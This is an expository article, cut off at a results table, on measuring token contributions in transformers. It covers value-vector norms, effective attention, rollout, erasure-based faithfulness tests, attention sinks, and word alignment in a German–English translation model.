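# Measuring How Much Each Token Contributes in a Transformer: Value Norms, Decompositions and Interventions

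## How a transformer layer combines tokens, and what a contribution is

A transformer is a neural network that represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and uses those vectors to compute a prediction, such as the next word or the sentiment of a review. All current large language models use one, according to *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a paper on teaching AI literacy. In every layer, the vector at one position takes in information from the vectors at other positions. Methods for measuring token contributions estimate how much of the result comes from each token. The attention weight, the most visible number in the calculation, captures only part of a token's contribution, though much early work on interpreting transformers relied on it alone.

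### The parts of a layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates the resulting vectors, which have 512 entries each. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

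The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Write $x_j$ for the vector of token $j$, as a row. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To update position $i$, the head compares that position's query with every key:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)$$

The softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, called the attention weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{d'}$ offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with $d'$, the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and the output projection matrix $W^O$ maps the sum back to full width.

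The original model has eight heads, each handling vectors of 64 entries. Vaswani and colleagues join the eight results end to end and multiply the combined vector by one output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent description that is easier to reason about, in which the output matrix is cut into one block per head and each head's result is multiplied by its own block. In this description, the heads are independent and their outputs are added together.

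A residual connection adds the attention output to the old vector at position $i$, and another adds the feed-forward network's output to its input. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each position the residual stream. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far.

Layer normalization complicates that picture. It subtracts a vector's mean entry $m(u)$, divides by the standard deviation $s(u)$ of its entries, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, entry by entry:

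$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \frac{u - m(u)}{s(u)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Layer normalization can go in one of two places. Vaswani and colleagues normalize after each addition, so a block's result is $\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Block}(x))$. This arrangement is called post-LN, and BERT also uses it. In a pre-LN model, the result is $x + \mathrm{Block}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, so the block receives a normalized copy and the residual stream stays a plain sum. Post-LN rescales the accumulated sum at every block, so any measure of each token's contribution has to account for the normalization. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) does this by splitting the normalization among the tokens.

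The feed-forward network applies two linear maps with a non-linear function between them. In the original version that function sets negative entries to zero:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so it brings in no new tokens, but it can change how much the tokens already mixed into a vector matter. Because it includes a non-linear step, its output for a sum of vectors is not the sum of its outputs for each vector.

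### Encoders, decoders and both together

The tokens a position can draw on depend on the kind of model. In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, every position can draw on all the others, both before and after it. When these models classify a text, the classifier usually takes only the last-layer vector of one special token at the start of the input. To fill in a hidden word, they use the vector at the mask token that replaces it.

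A decoder-only model such as GPT-2 or GPT-3 predicts the next token, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. To ensure this, the model sets the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this design.

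An encoder-decoder model, the original translation architecture, has an encoder stack and a decoder stack. The encoder processes the source sentence, and the decoder produces the translation token by token. Each decoder layer has an extra attention block whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder's output. Tokens in both the source sentence and the target prefix, the part of the translation already produced, can therefore contribute to a predicted word.

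### One head's output as a sum over tokens

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a head in a form on which most later methods build. A head computes $\big(\sum_j \alpha_{i,j} v_j\big) W^O$. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so the output projection can move inside:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

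Here $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the matrix and bias that produce the value vector, and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector of token $j$. Token $j$ contributes exactly $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ to the output of this head at position $i$. The length of this contribution is $\alpha_{i,j}\,\|f(x_j)\|$, so a token with a large weight can still contribute very little if its transformed vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues report this for BERT's separator tokens.

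Suppose a head attends to two tokens. Token A has weight 0.8 and transformed value vector (0.1, 0), and token B has weight 0.2 and vector (0, 3). Each token adds its weight times its vector to the output, so A adds (0.08, 0) and B adds (0, 0.6). B's contribution is 7.5 times as long as A's, even though A's weight is four times B's.

For a whole attention block, token $j$'s part is also summed over heads, giving $\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)$. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the vectors first and then take the length. Adding up the lengths instead can give a different result. If one head adds (1, 0) for a token and another adds (−1, 0), the lengths add up to 2, but the token's net part is zero. They leave out the block's output bias, a fixed vector that does not come from any token.

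The same idea extends from one block to a whole network. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write the vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

$$x_i^\ell = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^\ell$$

where $x_{i\leftarrow k}^\ell$ is the contribution vector of input token $k$. To rank tokens, a method has to reduce each contribution vector to a single number, the contribution score. The Euclidean norm is one choice among several, and the reduction throws away direction.

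### Three things "contribution" can mean

In ordinary use, "contribution" can mean what a token adds to the output, what would happen without the token, or how the output would respond if the token's vector changed slightly. The sum gives only the first of these, and the three differ even in the two-token head above.

Removal first. If the head can no longer read token $j$, the softmax redistributes that token's weight among the others, and the output shifts by

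$$y_i - y_i^{\text{without } j} = \frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{1-\alpha_{i,j}}\,\big(f(x_j) - y_i\big)$$

This differs from $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ because dropping a token raises the weights on the others. If a token's transformed vector equals the output, dropping it has no effect, however much it adds. But the output can change a lot when a token that adds nothing is dropped, since the other tokens then get more weight. Without A, the weight on B rises from 0.2 to 1 and the output changes from (0.08, 0.6) to (0, 3).

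The sensitivity of $y_i$ to $f(x_j)$ is the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $f(x_j)$, which is $\alpha_{i,j}$ when the weights are held fixed. Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a simpler sum, $b = \sum ka$, where the gradient with respect to $a$ is $k$, whatever the size of $a$. A gradient used this way therefore ignores the size of the vector being weighted, as an attention weight does.

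| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Transformed value vector | (0.1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Length of what the token adds | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Length of the shift if the head cannot read the token | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| Shift per unit of change in the transformed vector | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Token B ranks highest on the first measure of contribution and token A on the other two, even though all the arithmetic is correct. When two methods disagree about a real model, they may be measuring different things.

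These definitions overlap somewhat in practical methods. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects to deleting a token's vector from a layer's input because this also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights that the analysis was supposed to explain. It instead proposes Value Zeroing, which sets only the token's value vectors to zero and leaves the weights unchanged. Inside a single head without biases, this removes exactly $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, so removal and addition give the same contribution. They differ again after normalization and the feed-forward network. For gradients, *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) describes the common variant that multiplies the gradient by the input embedding, so that the score also takes the size of the input into account.

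### Rollout: from one layer to many

In the first layer $x_j$ belongs to token $j$ alone. By the fifth it already holds material from other tokens, so a score for position $j$ is no longer a score for the word that stood there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace scores back to the input:

$$R^{L} = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}, \qquad \hat{A}^{\ell} = 0.5\,A^{\ell} + 0.5\,I$$

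$A^\ell$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Entry $(i,j)$ of $R^L$ estimates the influence of input token $j$ on position $i$ in the top layer. The matrix product treats each entry as a proportion passed along, multiplies the proportions along every path from $j$ to $i$, and adds the results.

If the second token in a two-token decoder always gives weight 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself, rollout halves both weights and adds 0.5 to the second token's own share for the residual connection. This gives the first token a share of 0.3 and the second 0.7. The first token's share rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 after two layers and about 0.99 after twelve. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this drift towards early tokens, and advise normalizing for the number of positions each token can draw on before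 applying rollout to a decoder.

The rollout formula assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. It also assumes that attention weights can be used without value vectors, although later methods keep the multiplication and put better scores into the matrices. Given these assumptions, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden vectors evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also doesn't depend on the class being explained, so the scores for "positive" and "negative" are the same.

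### Erasure tests

Nobody has a list of true contributions to check a method against. The usual substitute is to erase tokens according to the method's ranking and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, give two measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation ranks highest:

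$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full input, 0.40 without the top tokens, and 0.90 with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both favor the explanation. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes numbers from different sources easy to misread.

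AOPC has two meanings as well. For DeYoung and colleagues it is the "area over the perturbation curve", an average of either measure over several cut-offs (the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens). Modarressi and colleagues use it for the average drop in the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ over $N$ test examples after masking $K$ percent of the tokens, and the abbreviation has that sense from here on:

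$$\mathrm{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,p(\hat{y}\mid x_n) - p(\hat{y}\mid \tilde{x}_n^{(K)})\Big]$$

where $\tilde{x}_n^{(K)}$ is the masked input. A higher value is better when the masked tokens are the ones ranked most important, and a lower value when they are the least important. Modarressi and colleagues replace tokens with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them, because BERT met masked sentences throughout its pretraining, whereas a sentence with holes in it may confuse the model for reasons unrelated to the missing words.

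To compute blank-out scores, Abnar and Zuidema replace each input token in turn with an unknown-word token and record how much the probability of the correct class changes. Researchers then compute the rank correlation between these scores and those of the method under test. The other measures use the predicted class instead of the correct one, which matters only when the model misclassifies an example.

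All of these tests rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Language often violates it. If a review describes a film as both "superb" and "wonderful", erasing either word alone may barely change the prediction, so each gets a score near zero, even though erasing both could reverse the prediction.

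### Faithfulness and plausibility

Erasure tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Comparing an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as evidence measures only plausibility, because the model may have reached its answer some other way.

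Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decided. They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone able to recognize the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation. Since an explanation simplifies the model, some input will always expose a mismatch, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict.

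## Why BERT's heavily attended separator tokens contribute little

BERT's input includes special tokens that don't represent words. [CLS] starts every input, and [SEP], the separator, ends each passage of text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that BERT attends heavily to [SEP], but that changing that attention hardly affects its predictions. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues explained this mismatch by measuring the vectors that the attention weights multiply, a method they call norm-based analysis.

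### The separator puzzle

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment held two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, with a [SEP] after each paragraph. The two separators together would get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly, but in layers 6 to 10 they get more than half. Early layers attend more to [CLS], and the last layers attend more to periods and commas.

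Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing, when a head's function does not apply. For example, in head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the most-attended word is the right verb 86.8 percent of the time. Words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in that head. The separator probably does not gather information about the whole passage for other heads to read. If it did, heads updating the [SEP] position should draw on the whole passage, but more than 90 percent of their attention goes to the two separators.

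To test the idea, they computed the gradient of BERT's loss on masked words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, the gradients for attention to [SEP] are very small. The formula for a head's output suggests why. Since $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to one weight is the vector that the weight multiplies, so for a loss $\mathcal{L}$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

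A short $f(x_j)$ is enough to make this gradient small, however large the weight is.

### Scoring a token by the length of what it adds

Kobayashi and colleagues score token $j$ by the length of its weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$. For a block with several heads $h$, they sum the token's weighted vectors across heads and take the length of the result, $\|\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)\|$.

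Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and a word a weight of 0.2, and their transformed value vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4. The weighted vectors then have norms of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for [SEP] and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for the word. [SEP] receives 80 percent of the attention weight but accounts for only a third of the summed norms (0.4 out of 1.2).

Summing the heads' vectors first allows for cancellation between heads, but not for cancellation between the vectors of different tokens.

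### Weights and norms in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the score to pretrained BERT-base, using 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared. The sequences averaged 122 tokens.

If every transformed value vector $f(x)$ in a head had the same length, attention weights and the norms of the weighted vectors would rank tokens identically. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore first measured the coefficient of variation of $\|f(x)\|$ (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It averaged 0.22 across heads, so a typical norm lies within about 22 percent of its head's mean, but in the most variable head, in layer 2, norms ran from 0.96 to 12.66.

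Most of this variation comes from the value and output matrices. The lengths of the vectors entering the attention block have a coefficient of variation of only 0.12, probably because layer normalization has just evened them out. The matrices stretch some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others in every head that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled.

An average spread of 22 percent could not by itself offset weights as lopsided as those on [SEP]. The offset is possible because short vectors and large weights tend to occur together on particular tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises and 0 when their rankings are unrelated:

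| Token | Rank correlation of weight and norm |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The paper's appendix instead describes these figures as correlations between the weight and the weighted norm $\|\alpha f(x)\|$. The main finding does not depend on which description is right, because the averages for each head also show that, in most heads, [SEP] has either a high weight and a low norm or the reverse. After the two are multiplied, [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation generally contribute little, despite their large weights.

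These tokens are also all common. In a vocabulary of about 30,000, the period is the second most frequent entry, the comma third, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. To test whether frequent words in general contribute less in BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues compared each word's frequency rank with its average weight and norm over all heads. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the norm and 0.06 for the weight. Rank 1 is the most frequent word, so a positive correlation means rarer words tend to have longer vectors.

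Without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation with the norm is still 0.69, so those few tokens do not produce the result. The correlation with the weight rises to 0.28, which means that among ordinary words, attention weights also tend to be higher for rarer words, though the trend is much weaker than for norms. Kobayashi and colleagues apply the same score to a translation model in the other half of the paper.

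### Attention as a "no-op"

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot simply decline to read anything. It can, however, put most of its weight on a token with a short vector. The output of a head is never longer than the sum of its scores:

$$\|y_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

If a head gives 0.95 of its attention weight to a [SEP] vector of length 0.5 and the remaining 0.05 to word vectors of length 4, its output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.675. If the words got all the weight, the length could be up to 4. The residual connection adds the head's output to the token's existing vector, so the smaller output barely changes that vector.

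Kobayashi and colleagues take their results as support for the no-op hypothesis. The norms show how heavy attention can bring in little information, which the weights alone could not show. But they only measured vector lengths in a pretrained model, and did not remove [SEP] or test a version of BERT fine-tuned for a task. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that fine-tuned versions of BERT attend heavily to [CLS] and [SEP], to a degree that varies with the task. It also warns against the common practice of studying only attention between words, which is unsafe if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs.

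### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had approached the problem by correcting the attention weights. Stack a head's transformed value vectors as the rows of a matrix $T$. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, the head's output at all positions is $AT$. Some combinations of the rows of $T$ may add up to zero, and adding such a combination to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Together these combinations form the left null space of $T$. Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a part inside this space and a part at right angles to it:

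$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel} T = 0, \qquad AT = A^{\perp} T$$

They call $A^{\perp}$ the effective attention, since only this part affects the output.

In the example of [SEP] and the word, the correction depends on whether the two vectors point in the same direction. If they point in different directions, no combination of them cancels, and effective attention stays at 0.8 and 0.2. If they point the same way, a weight of 8 on [SEP] cancels a weight of −1 on the word, because 8 × 0.5 = 1 × 4. Removing this canceling component from the attention weights leaves about 0.04 on [SEP] and 0.30 on the word, which give the same output. The norm-based scores are 0.4 and 0.8 in both cases.

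How much effective attention can remove from raw attention depends on sequence length. The rank of $T$ cannot exceed the dimension of the head's value vectors, which is 64 in BERT, so for a sequence of $n > 64$ tokens, its null space has at least $n - 64$ dimensions. Brunner and colleagues found no difference between effective and raw attention for shorter Wikipedia sequences, but above 64 tokens the correlation between the two fell as the sequences grew. They also proved that, for long enough sequences, infinitely many sets of valid attention weights generally give exactly the same output, which is a separate reason not to treat the weights as an explanation.

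Effective attention and norm-based analysis give consistent results for [SEP]. The peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappears under effective attention, as does a sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the comparison on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and found that effective attention gives little weight to [SEP] and punctuation but not to [CLS].

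Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention shows only whether a weight cancels, not how much the vectors scale it, and that it leaves the weights unchanged for short inputs. The corrected weights can also be negative and may not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) makes them sum to 1 again by appending a column of ones to $T$ before computing the null space. Brunner and colleagues had considered this restriction but rejected it because the corrected weights would still contain a part that has no effect on the output.

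### Attention sinks in current language models

Researchers now call a token an attention sink if it receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. In decoder-only language models, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special beginning-of-text marker.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight is above 0.3. On inputs of 64 tokens, 99 percent of heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink, compared with 97 percent in Mistral-7B and 77 percent in GPT-2 XL. In LLaMA3-8B, 91 percent of heads still have one when the input is random tokens, so the sink does not depend on meaningful text.

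Like [SEP] in BERT, the first token in LLaMA3-8B receives large attention weights but has short value vectors. These are much shorter than other tokens' value vectors, although the first token's residual stream vector is far longer, mostly because of a few enormous entries. Normalization before the attention block preserves these entries and shrinks the rest, so the key and value matrices receive a very unusual vector. The first token's keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which is enough to produce high attention scores.

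*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared value norms in five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The median norm of the sink's value vector was 5 to 30 percent of the norm of a typical value vector in the same head. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1-8B. They measured the vectors after the output projection, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, so the short vectors are not an artifact of leaving out that projection.

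Guo and colleagues also studied how sinks form by training a one-layer, single-head transformer on an artificial language. Each sequence opens with a start token. Most characters are drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous character. But the character after any of three triggers ("t", "e" and the space) is a copy of the one before the trigger. The trained head does the copying, and the feed-forward network predicts everything else. Setting the head's output to zero ruins the copying but doesn't affect the other predictions.

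At ordinary characters, where the head has nothing useful to add, it attends to the start token. During training, the start token's attention weight grows because its value vector is short, so attending to it does little harm. The larger weight makes whatever the vector still adds more damaging, so the vector shrinks further, which lets the weight grow again. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1, the weight did not grow and the vector did not shrink.

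They found similar dynamics during the training of OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model. In Llama 2-7B, they identified a head in layer 16 that is active on GitHub code but attends to the sink on Wikipedia text. Clark and colleagues had suspected this behavior in BERT, and Llama 2-7B is more than fifty times as large.

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, have no fixed first token to serve as a sink. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that the sink moves between rounds but still occurs at tokens with short value vectors. In LLaDA, the average value norm was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79.

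### Norm scores tested on current models

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested whether norms identify the tokens that matter in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked tokens in each head, zeroed the transformed value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If a ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens should increase perplexity a lot, and zeroing the bottom tokens should increase it only a little.

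Raw attention weights gave the worst rankings. Multiplying them by the norm improved the rankings, and accounting for the vectors' direction improved them further. Cunningham and Cirone excluded sink tokens from the main test because removing them does disproportionate damage. The improvement therefore cannot come simply from ranking sinks lower, so norms must also carry information about ordinary tokens.

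Norms have been less successful at picking out whole heads. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads involved in processing stories. Citing Kobayashi and colleagues, they measured the norm of each head's total output and selected heads whose norm was larger on more story-like texts. They then disabled those heads and measured how strongly the increase in loss correlated with how story-like a text was. The correlation was −0.01 in GPT-2 Small, 0.13 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B.

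The same test gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.84 for individual neurons selected by their activation. The norm of a head's output shows how much the head writes, but in this case it was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that output. This result is only indirect evidence about token scores, because a head's output combines the contributions of every token it reads.

### Why a token that adds almost nothing can still matter

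Norm-based analysis measures what a token adds. A sink also takes up weight that would otherwise go to other tokens, and this effect does not appear in its score. To see how large it can be, separate the sink $s$ from everything else the head reads:

$$y_i = \alpha_{i,s}\, f(x_s) + (1 - \alpha_{i,s})\,\bar{y}_i$$

Here $\bar{y}_i$ is the output the head would produce if it could not attend to the sink and the softmax distributed all the weight among the remaining tokens. When $f(x_s)$ is close to zero, the head's output is approximately $\bar{y}_i$ multiplied by $1 - \alpha_{i,s}$, so more attention to the sink makes the output smaller.

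In the example with [SEP] and one word, [SEP] has a weight of 0.8. Blocking [SEP] would raise the word's weight from 0.2 to 1 and its contribution from 0.8 to 4. The score of 0.4 for [SEP] does not reflect this fivefold increase. The gradients that Clark and colleagues computed miss it too, because they are calculated as if each weight could change while the others stayed fixed.

Gu and colleagues provide direct evidence that models use this effect. They trained small LLaMA-style models (about 60 million parameters) and varied the attention mechanism. In one version, every head had an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero, so attending to the slot added nothing to the head's output.

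| Attention mechanism | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra slot | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Extra key, value fixed at zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Extra value vector only | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid weights, scaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid weights, free to take any sum | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |

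The empty slot completely took over the first token's role as a sink. Removing such a slot after training caused a significant drop in performance, even though its norm-based score would always be zero. A sink needs a value that does little harm. When Gu and colleagues fixed the slot's value at a vector of length 20 instead of zero, only 1.5 percent of heads used it as a sink, and the first token became a sink again in 26 percent.

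The last two rows of the table suggest the cause. Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, and sinks almost disappear when the weights do not have to sum to 1. The same held in models with 1 billion parameters, where the share of heads with a sink fell from 45 to 2.5 percent, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

Zhang and colleagues found that an extra token can improve a model even when its value vectors are zero. They gave diffusion language models a token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 35.2 to 48.9 percent on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and from 44.7 to 55.5 percent on easy science questions. Accuracy fell on one of the eight benchmarks. When they set the token's value vectors to zero in every layer, the scores on those two tests were almost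 the same, at 48.8 and 55.7 percent. The gains were smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

These experiments show that a sink can be useful without adding anything, but in existing language models the small vector it adds may also matter. Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the sink's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, without redistributing its attention weight, and perplexity rose steadily. They found that the sink's value vector tends to point slightly away from those of the other tokens. They propose that it cancels some of the unwanted content that many small attention weights add.

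*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that handle several kinds of input. Because most positions attend strongly to the sink, its value vector acts as a shared bias added to their outputs. Some sinks have long value vectors, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions. Researchers still disagree about how much sinks affect the output. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, cites both work that treats the sink as a no-op and newer work in which it carries global information that shapes the output.

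The results from Zhang and colleagues and from Cunningham and Cirone are compatible. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the empty token in place, so the other weights could adapt to it, whereas Cunningham and Cirone changed a trained model that had learned to rely on its small vector.

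## Extracting word alignments from a German–English translation model

Bilingual annotators can mark which source words each translated word corresponds to, and contribution scores can be compared with these links. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested norm-based analysis on a German–English translation model, and norms matched the annotators' links better than attention weights did. However, another choice in the experiment affected the match more than the choice between norms and weights. A good match also does not show that a score is faithful to the model.

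### Gold alignments and the alignment error rate

Word alignment is the task of linking the words of a sentence to the corresponding words of its translation. Och and Ney (2003), in *Comparison of Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as a set of pairs of word positions, so a word can have one link, several or none. They warn that "correspondence" between words is subjective. Annotators therefore often distinguish sure links, which a method has to find, from possible links, which it may include without penalty. These annotations are called a gold alignment.

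The alignment error rate (AER) compares a method's links with the gold alignment. If $A$ is the set of links that the method proposes, $S$ the set of sure links, and $P$ the set of possible links, which includes the sure ones, then

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

A lower AER is better, and papers usually report it as a percentage. For example, the German sentence "Er hat das Buch gelesen" can be translated as "He read the book". The sure links are He–Er, read–gelesen, the–das and book–Buch, while read–hat is only a possible link because "hat" is an auxiliary verb. If a method proposes He–Er, read–hat, the–das and book–gelesen, two of its four links are in $S$ and three are in $P$, so the AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4), or 37.5 percent.

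### From attention scores to links

The decoder of a translation model takes in the source sentence through an extra attention block in each layer, called cross-attention. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) quotes several earlier warnings that the attention weights from this block can differ widely from a word alignment, even though they look like one.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and four heads per attention block on Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. They then gave it German sentences together with the reference English translations, feeding in the reference words one by one instead of letting the model choose its own. At each decoder step $i$, they picked the source word $j$ with the highest score in a given layer, using either weights or norms:

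$$\arg\max_j \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \arg\max_j \Big\|\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)\Big\|$$

The model splits rare words into pieces, so they averaged the scores over the pieces of each English word and summed them over the pieces of each German word. If the end-of-sentence token, `</s>`, had the highest score for an English word, they counted that word as unaligned.

### Pairing a decoder step with a word

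Each decoder step involves two English words, the one the decoder has just taken as input and the one it is about to predict, and an alignment link could belong to either. Output-word pairing assigns the link to the predicted word, and input-word pairing assigns it to the input word. Both methods use the same scores, shifted by one step.

In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, the input word is "a" and the output word is "student". Heads in early layers give their highest scores to "ein", the translation of "a", and heads in later layers to "Schüler", the translation of "student". Pairing an early layer's highest-scoring word with the input word therefore gives the correct link a–ein, while pairing it with the output word gives the wrong link student–ein.

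The layers differ because the residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of the input word and ends as the basis for predicting the next one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, measured this change by training small networks to recover each word from the decoder's vectors. The networks could identify more than 98 percent of input words from any layer, but at most 83.5 percent of output words, which were hard to identify from the lower layers.

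Input-word pairing has two further advantages. First, the input word is always the reference word, whereas the model may predict a different word. Second, the model computes cross-attention after receiving the input word but before choosing the output word. For example, "Gestern kam er an" could become "Yesterday he arrived" or "He arrived yesterday". The attention weights at the first step are the same for both translations, although the first output word should be linked to "Gestern" in one and "er" in the other. Chen and colleagues make this argument in general form.

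### The gain from norms and the gain from pairing

The table gives the AER that Kobayashi and colleagues found in the best layer, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. It includes a second model with eight heads per block instead of four.

| Pairing | Weights, 4 heads | Norms, 4 heads | Weights, 8 heads | Norms, 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output word | 47.7 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 43.4 |
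| Input word | 29.8 | 25.0 | 38.7 | 26.3 |

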